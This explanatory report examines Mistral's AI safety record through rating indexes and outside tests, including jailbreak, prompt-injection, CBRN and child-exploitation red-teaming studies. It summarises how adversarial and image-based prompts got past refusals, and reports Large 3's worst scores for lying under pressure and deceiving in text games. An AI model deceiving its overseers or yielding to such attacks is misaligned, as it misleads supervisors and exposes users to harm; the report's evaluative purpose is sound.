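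Raters are right to mark Mistral down for some of what it hasn't disclosed, because it promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and to explain what part outsiders play in checking its work. Critics have a weaker case over system prompts, because Mistral does not appear to have promised to publish them.

The institute also cannot verify most of what companies report, so it has to assume that information is true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

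The grades also predate Large 4, whose outside red teaming is directly relevant to the indicator for testing before release. Mistral might still get only partial credit, since the indicator also covers who the testers were, how much access they had and whether they could publish.

### Whose view of safety the index reflects

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, chose the indicators. It made existential safety one-sixth of the overall score, although it says the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. Under one information-sharing indicator, companies earn credit for having endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Under another, they earn credit for answering the institute's survey. Mensch does not believe in AGI, so he would presumably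 reject the call and see little reason to care about the survey.

Some reviewers have also taken public positions. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for regulation. But the reviewers don't all agree. One complained that the companies' tests rest on an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" disconnected from the risks people actually face, including death.

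Whatever one thinks of these choices, they do not explain why Mistral came last. If the institute dropped existential safety altogether, Mistral's 1.98 points would be spread over five domains instead of six:

1.98 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.40

That is the most Mistral could score, since some of the 1.98 points may have come from the dropped domain, and it is still well below the 0.7 needed for a D-minus. Changing the domain weights would not help either, because Mistral did not get a higher letter grade than any other company in any domain. By letter grades, it could at most tie. Different indicators within the domains might change the order, but they would have to favour Mistral quite strongly.

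### Mistral's reply

When AFP asked Mistral about coming last, the company replied that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing AI models, eNCA reports. Mistral was presumably referring to its open models.

Mistral has a point on at least one indicator. The institute marks companies on whether they stop people from removing safeguards through further training, and a company that publishes its weights can do very little about that. But publishing weights helps on other indicators. The privacy indicator includes whether users can run a powerful model on their own machines, and the outside research indicator includes access to models.

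Most of the remaining indicators have little to do with how a company releases its models. A developer of open models can test for dangerous capabilities, pay people to report flaws and protect whistleblowers as easily as anyone else.

DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish the weights of their flagship models, and both scored higher. This comparison is slightly unfair to Mistral, since the Future of Life Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under. For example, Chinese law requires AI companies to label generated content, which earns them credit for watermarking. But Mistral is also subject to a demanding AI law, and could have gained credit by publicly describing how it complies.

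A better objection would be that the reviewers hold every company to the same standard, even though weaker models reasonably need less testing. But Mistral would first have to show that its models lack the dangerous abilities in question, most obviously by publishing the kind of tests the institute was looking for.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition appeared in December 2025, measures only what companies disclose about how they build and release their models. Researchers score one model per company on a list of questions, giving one point for each adequate public answer and zero otherwise. They publish the reason for each decision and an example of an answer that would have passed, so readers can check the scores.

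For Mistral, they chose Medium 3, whose weights the company keeps private. Mistral earned two points in Stanford CRFM's scoring of the first 46 questions, which cover the model's training data, computing power, construction, accessibility and capabilities. Both points were for disclosing information a customer would want before buying. One was for explaining how the model connects to tools and other software, and the other was for publishing test results at launch, such as 92.1% on HumanEval, a coding test.

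Mistral scored zero on all 20 questions about data, including where it got the data and how much it used. It also scored zero on the questions about how much computation training took, how long training lasted and what it cost.

Partial answers usually earn nothing. Mistral got no point for code because it published code for running and adapting its models but not for training them. It gives free credits to "Ambassadors", whom it selects partly for a record of promoting the company, but it describes no similar scheme for researchers. This matters for safety because researchers who want to study a model with private weights depend on the developer for access.

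The choice of model also lowered the score of Mistral, which is known for its open models. Large 3, released in the same month as the index, would probably have earned three or four more points because Mistral published its weights, described its size and architecture, and gave the number and type of chips used to train it. The total for these questions would still have been only about six out of 46, because Mistral refuses to discuss training data for any of its models.

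A low score here is weak evidence of danger. Some questions are about how much data workers earn or how much water training used, and a developer could answer all of these and still release a model that helps people make nerve agents. But a few answers would be relevant to catastrophic risk, such as how much computation the company used and how it filtered its training data.

### SaferAI's "very weak" rating

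In October 2024, SaferAI graded six companies on how they red-teamed their models and on their strategies for anticipating threats and reducing risk. TIME reported in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) that Mistral and Meta both had "very weak" risk management. xAI did even worse, with 0 out of 5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", and Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate".

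The rating is more than two years old and predates every Mistral model discussed in this section. SaferAI has also changed what it measures. In July 2025 it scored the companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% if the framework did not mention the criterion to 100% for exemplary practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). There is nothing to score if a company has no framework, so applying this method to Mistral would mostly confirm that it lacks one.

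Meta is a more informative case because it was rated as poorly as Mistral in 2024 and improved its position within two years. It published a framework, and by July 2025 its SaferAI score had risen from 14% to 22%, while Anthropic led with 35% (MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025)). A year later Meta climbed from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index, and the institute listed its more detailed framework as progress. Meta may have become more careful, or it may only have written more down.

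xAI has published a framework but fell from fourth to seventh in the index and got an F overall. Reviewers criticised the company because its chatbot, Grok, reportedly mass-produced sexual images of children. Companies can therefore lose marks for what their products do, even when they have more safety documents than Mistral.

### How far the raters agree

The three raters are not fully independent. SaferAI supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for the Future of Life Institute's safety-frameworks domain, although the institute's reviewers did the grading. All three also depend heavily on what companies make public, so they would all have missed any extensive testing that Mistral kept secret. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence that Mistral discloses little, but much weaker evidence that it tests little.

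Stanford's result is the most useful check on the charge that raters are biased. Its researchers asked mostly about data, hardware and access, so a campaigner's view of human extinction cannot explain Mistral's very low score there.

The automated tests in the current-harms domain are a better guide to the models themselves, because they don't depend on what a company discloses. Their results still vary with the set-up. MLCommons rated an older Mistral model "Very Good" with a filter on its answers, while Large 3 came last on the tests in the institute's index.

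## How Mistral's models behave under outside tests

The newest broad outside results for a Mistral model are from May 2026 and appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Large 3 came last on four sets of tests, by margins that varied a lot.

| Collection of tests | Better score | Large 3 | The seven other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (Stanford) | Higher | 0.67 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
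| AIR-Bench | Higher | 0.40 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| TrustLLM | Higher | 0.50 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | Lower | 69.3 | 34.8 to 60.2 |

### What Large 3 refused

The gap was widest on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that break government rules or companies' own policies. A model's score is the share of requests it properly refuses. Large 3 refused about 40% overall. In the category that includes cyber misuse, it refused 21%, while the next-worst model, from DeepSeek, refused 70%.

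In at least one oddity in the published figures, the overall score for Google's Gemini is lower than all four of its category scores. An error of that size could not explain Mistral's gap. Mistral's low score may be partly deliberate. The requests also cover matters such as defamation and privacy, and a company that wants its technology to be "neutral" may not want its models to refuse all of them. That explanation is less convincing for cyber misuse, which Mistral's usage policy now forbids.

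Last place on HELM Safety is less secure. One of its five tests, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to look for social bias. Large 3 scored 0.14, well below what random guessing among three options would give, so it may have written its answers in a form that the marking program did not accept. Gemini scored 0.00 on the same test, yet its published average matches the average of its four other scores, so somebody seems to have left the zero out. The same treatment would give Large 3:

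(0.47 + 0.91 + 0.90 + 0.94) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.81

That would put it ahead of Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which would get about 0.77.

The 0.47 in that sum is the more serious result. It comes from HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, or tricks to get past its refusals. No other model scored below 0.68. Large 3 did much better on SimpleSafetyTests (0.91), whose harmful requests are blunt. On XSTest, which penalises a model both for refusing harmless questions and for answering harmful ones, it scored 0.94, the same as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. So Large 3 usually refuses plainly harmful requests, but it is easier to trick than the other models.

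The Center for AI Safety tests models for biological weapons risk with questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that experts consider dangerous enough to refuse. Large 3 and DeepSeek's model refused none of them. Gemini and the models from Alibaba and Z.ai refused fewer than 2%, and GPT-5.5 refused 16%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.3 refused more than half.

Other evidence suggests that this weakness is industry-wide. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that monitors catastrophic AI risks, reported in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that only 15% of the models it tracked in 2025 refused more than 80% of harmful requests on one biology test. Another 35% refused fewer than 20%. Mistral therefore shares this weakness with much richer companies, though that does not make it less dangerous.

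### Agents and dishonesty

The dashboard also includes a test in which attackers try to make an agent reveal confidential information or disobey its instructions. Some of the attacks are prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Large 3 scored 90.9, where lower is better. DeepSeek's model did equally badly, and Grok 4.3 did barely better. GPT-5.5 scored 41.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5.

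A company that connects Large 3 to its internal systems should therefore give it very few permissions. The test does not measure loss of control, since a person is attacking the agent throughout, but it would still be risky for a power company to use an agent that strangers can redirect.

Two other tests bear more directly on loss of control. MASK tests whether a model will state something it does not believe under pressure, and Large 3 had the worst score of the eight models (58.6, against 9.9 for GPT-5.5). It also had the worst score for deception in Machiavelli, a set of text-based games. In TextQuests, a different set of games, it caused slightly less wanton harm than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

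Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest system could mislead the people supervising it. That is reasonable, but a model that lies when a prompt pushes it to may have no aims of its own. Large 3's results are a reason to distrust what it reports about its own work, but they are weak evidence that it would try to escape oversight.

Government institutes have also tested Mistral's models, but the results are limited evidence of how the models behave. In early 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and the institutes listed the lack of standard grading rules among its limitations.

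France and the European Commission both took part in a later exercise that tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave agents tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, and passed a prompt-injection task if it did the user's harmless work while ignoring the hidden instruction. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could do no real damage. The institutes identify the agents only as "Model A", a large closed model, and "Model B", a smaller open one, so outsiders cannot tell whether either is Mistral's.

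### Cyber requests and the newest open models

Large 4 replaced Large 3 in October 2026, and no comparable outside safety scores for it appear to be public. The closest evidence is about its open-weight competitors. *CyberDualEval* (November 2026) tested ten models on security work that could help either an attacker or a defender. Some tasks asked for a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating that a flaw is real, and others for an exploit, which takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark classifies 703 of its 1,290 steps as risky.

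Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including requests for 157 proofs of concept that the benchmark rates as lower-risk. The three open-weight models rarely refused. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo-V2.6-Pro ten times and GLM-5.3 never.

GLM-5.3's result helps in interpreting Mistral's claims. In Mistral's own comparison, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests and GLM-5.3 refused 87%, yet GLM-5.3 refused nothing in *CyberDualEval*. This is probably because Mistral used plainly malicious requests, while much of the work in *CyberDualEval* looks like ordinary security research. A model that refuses most requests of the first kind can evidently still accept the second. Large 4 would probably refuse little in *CyberDualEval* too, since it readily reproduced real flaws in CyberGym-E2E.

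The closed models did not always refuse riskier requests more often. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones. These numbers give some support to Mistral's complaint that closed models cannot tell defence from attack. But the open models are no better at telling them apart, because they rarely refuse at all.

### CBRN requests to Mistral Small

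The most detailed published test of a Mistral model on CBRN weapons is Kumar, Birur and colleagues' *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (October 2025). They put 380 requests to each of ten models, first directly and then in two adversarial forms designed to get past refusals. Two people judged whether each answer was safe, and they agreed most of the time.

Mistral Small gave unsafe answers to between 89% and 96% of the CBRN requests, depending on the form of the request. Claude Opus 4, the best model, gave them to between 2% and 28%. Most models handled direct requests fairly well and adversarial ones badly (GPT-4.1's rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 84%), but Mistral Small handled both badly.

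All five researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells software for finding, removing and monitoring risks in AI systems, so their employer has a commercial reason to find problems. They wrote 200 of the requests themselves and took the other 180 from FORTRESS, a public benchmark. The comparison between companies is still informative, because every model got the same requests and the same judges. But Mistral Small is one of Mistral's smaller models, so its result is only weak evidence of how the company's flagship would have done.

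### The Pixtral study of May 2025

Five months earlier, Enkrypt AI had tested Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. Its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) got much more press. Both models are now old, so the report is mainly evidence of how Mistral's models behaved in early 2025.

Enkrypt AI wrote 500 adversarial prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about CBRN weapons, and turned each into a combination of image and text. The models answered in text only, and people helped review the answers. The company used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison. It ran Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud and Pixtral-12b through Mistral's own platform.

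On average, 68% of the prompts drew harmful content from the Mistral models, and 90% of the CBRN prompts did. Enkrypt AI (2025) led its press release with the claim that the models were 60 times more likely than the two rivals to produce child sexual exploitation material, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN information.

Ratios like these depend heavily on the smaller number. If a Mistral model gives 60 harmful answers in 100 and a rival gives 1, the ratio is 60. If the rival gives 2, the ratio falls to 30, even though the Mistral model's behavior hasn't changed.

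The study's own CBRN figures have this problem. A rate of 90% is 180 harmful answers to 200 prompts, and the ratios then imply the following for the rivals:

180 ÷ 18 = 10 harmful answers, or 5%

180 ÷ 40 = 4.5 harmful answers, or about 2%

The difference between "18 times" and "40 times" is therefore five or six answers out of 200. These counts are approximate, because Enkrypt AI reports the 90% for its whole CBRN test but the lower ratio for Pixtral-Large alone. It also describes the test inconsistently, as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics in one place and chemistry, biology and cybersecurity in another.

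The rate for child exploitation can be estimated in a similar way. If the 68% counts every prompt equally, the models gave 476 harmful answers to 700 prompts. Subtracting the 180 about CBRN leaves 296 out of 500, or 59%. Dividing that by 60 gives the rivals a rate of about 1%, or five answers, so a few more or fewer would have changed the 60-fold figure a great deal.

The rates published in Enkrypt AI's October study also show how much ratios can vary. Mistral Small's lowest rate was about 44 times Claude Opus 4's lowest, but its highest was only 3.4 times Claude's highest. The gap in percentage points varied much less, from 87 between the lowest rates to 68 between the highest. The plain rates are also a better guide than ratios for the Pixtral models. A model that answers nine in ten adversarial CBRN prompts has almost no working safeguard against them.

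### Mistral's reply and Thorn's

A Mistral spokesperson responded that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety", as Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. The spokesperson called red teaming for this kind of material essential, said "we are partnering with Thorn on the topic", and promised that Mistral would examine the results in detail.

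A spokesperson for Thorn, the child-protection charity behind the principles Mistral had signed the year before, told Davies that Thorn was not then working with Mistral specifically on any red teaming, although the two were in discussions. Mistral's statement would have led readers to think that Thorn was already helping to test its models. Mistral may have been referring to the principles when it spoke of a partnership, and they do commit it to testing.

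The reply Davies reports covers child safety but not the CBRN results. Mistral does not appear to have published the findings of its examination of the study.

### Two "Very Good" grades

Results from MLCommons look very different. In its French test, Mistral Large 24.11 was graded "Very Good" overall with output moderation switched on. *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* gives an earlier model the same overall grade in English. It does not mention moderation, whereas the French entry has "with output moderation" in its title, so the English grade probably describes the model alone.

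MLCommons grades a system "Very Good" if it breaks the rules less than half as often as a reference system built from the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. That reference can be quite unsafe. For indiscriminate weapons, the English grade boundaries imply that it gave a forbidden answer about 24% of the time, so a model could do so up to 12% of the time and still be "Very Good" in that category. In French the limit is about 15%.

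The test also assumes a user with harmful intentions but little or moderate knowledge, and MLCommons's experts wrote prompts that were meant to be clear-cut. MLCommons warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

### Passing one test and failing another

| Test | Mistral model | Kind of request | Extra filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
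| MLCommons, English | Large 2402 | Clear-cut | None mentioned | "Very Good" |
| MLCommons, French | Large 24.11 | Clear-cut | Yes | "Very Good" |
| Enkrypt AI | Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b | Adversarial, with images | None mentioned | 68% harmful answers |
| Kumar and colleagues | Mistral Small | Direct and adversarial CBRN requests | None mentioned | 89% to 96% unsafe answers |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Large 3 | Blunt | None mentioned | 0.91 out of 1 |
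| HarmBench | Large 3 | Tests resistance to jailbreaks | None mentioned | 0.47 out of 1 |

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from the kind of request they use. Large 3's two scores show this most clearly, because the requests changed while the model and the graders' general method stayed the same. A model learns to refuse from examples, and an adversarial request is one that its developer's examples did not prepare it for. Attackers can also use images to make such requests, and a model that has learned to refuse in text may not refuse when images are involved.

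Test results also depend on whether the model runs with a filter. Tests of the model alone are a better guide to what an attacker could do with open weights. The French result is closer to what a bank will experience if it buys the model and the filter together.

Neither explanation accounts for Mistral Small, which answered most direct CBRN requests. Its refusal training on that subject seems to have been weak. Mistral's bare models did not do badly on every test, since Large 2402 was rated "Very Good" in English. The table cannot show whether the company was getting better or worse, because it covers different models from different years.

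### Harmful answers and real added ability

None of these tests measures whether a Mistral model would help someone carry out an attack. To help, the model's answer would have to be correct and provide something that a search engine, a textbook or another model would not. The person would also need the skill and materials to use it. A tester who marks an answer as harmful has usually checked only that the model did not refuse and that the content looks dangerous.

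*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three ways to study misuse. Automated tests are broad and easy to repeat but poor at imitating the back-and-forth of a real attempt. Expert red teamers can follow up and judge whether an answer would work. Human uplift trials are the most direct method because they measure what people achieve with a model's help.

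Suppose 100 novices try a laboratory task with only a search engine, and 10 succeed. In a second group of 100 who also have the model, 12 succeed. Even if the model answered 90% of the second group's questions, it raised the success rate by only two percentage points. If 40 had succeeded with the same share of questions answered, the result would be alarming. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much the model helped.

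Kumar and colleagues cite earlier studies by OpenAI and Anthropic, which found that models added little to anyone's ability to make a biological weapon. The main obstacle was hands-on know-how, which people usually learn in a laboratory. That finding is now dated, because by late 2025, according to Concordia AI, four models were better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, which is part of that know-how. The 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, written by trained virologists, also cover practical problems of this kind.

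So Large 3's failure to refuse any dangerous virology questions is worrying only to the extent that its answers were correct, and the Future of Life Institute's figures measure refusals but not the accuracy of those answers. The figures also show that Large 3 had the worst calibration of the eight models on a difficult academic exam, meaning that its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was correct. This suggests that a novice would have trouble telling its good instructions from its bad ones, which might slow an attacker down but is an uncomfortable safeguard to rely on.

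The distinction matters much less for child exploitation, because abusive text is harmful in itself and someone who wants to manipulate a child can use a model's advice without a laboratory. The Pixtral models' rate of about 59% on those prompts is therefore closer to a measure of actual harm than their 90% on CBRN weapons.

The accuracy of a model's answers matters even more when its weights are open, because users can remove the refusals. The missing CBRN comparison between Large 4 and other open models would therefore be more useful than another refusal score. Outside researchers could run it, but they would need virologists or chemists to mark the answers.
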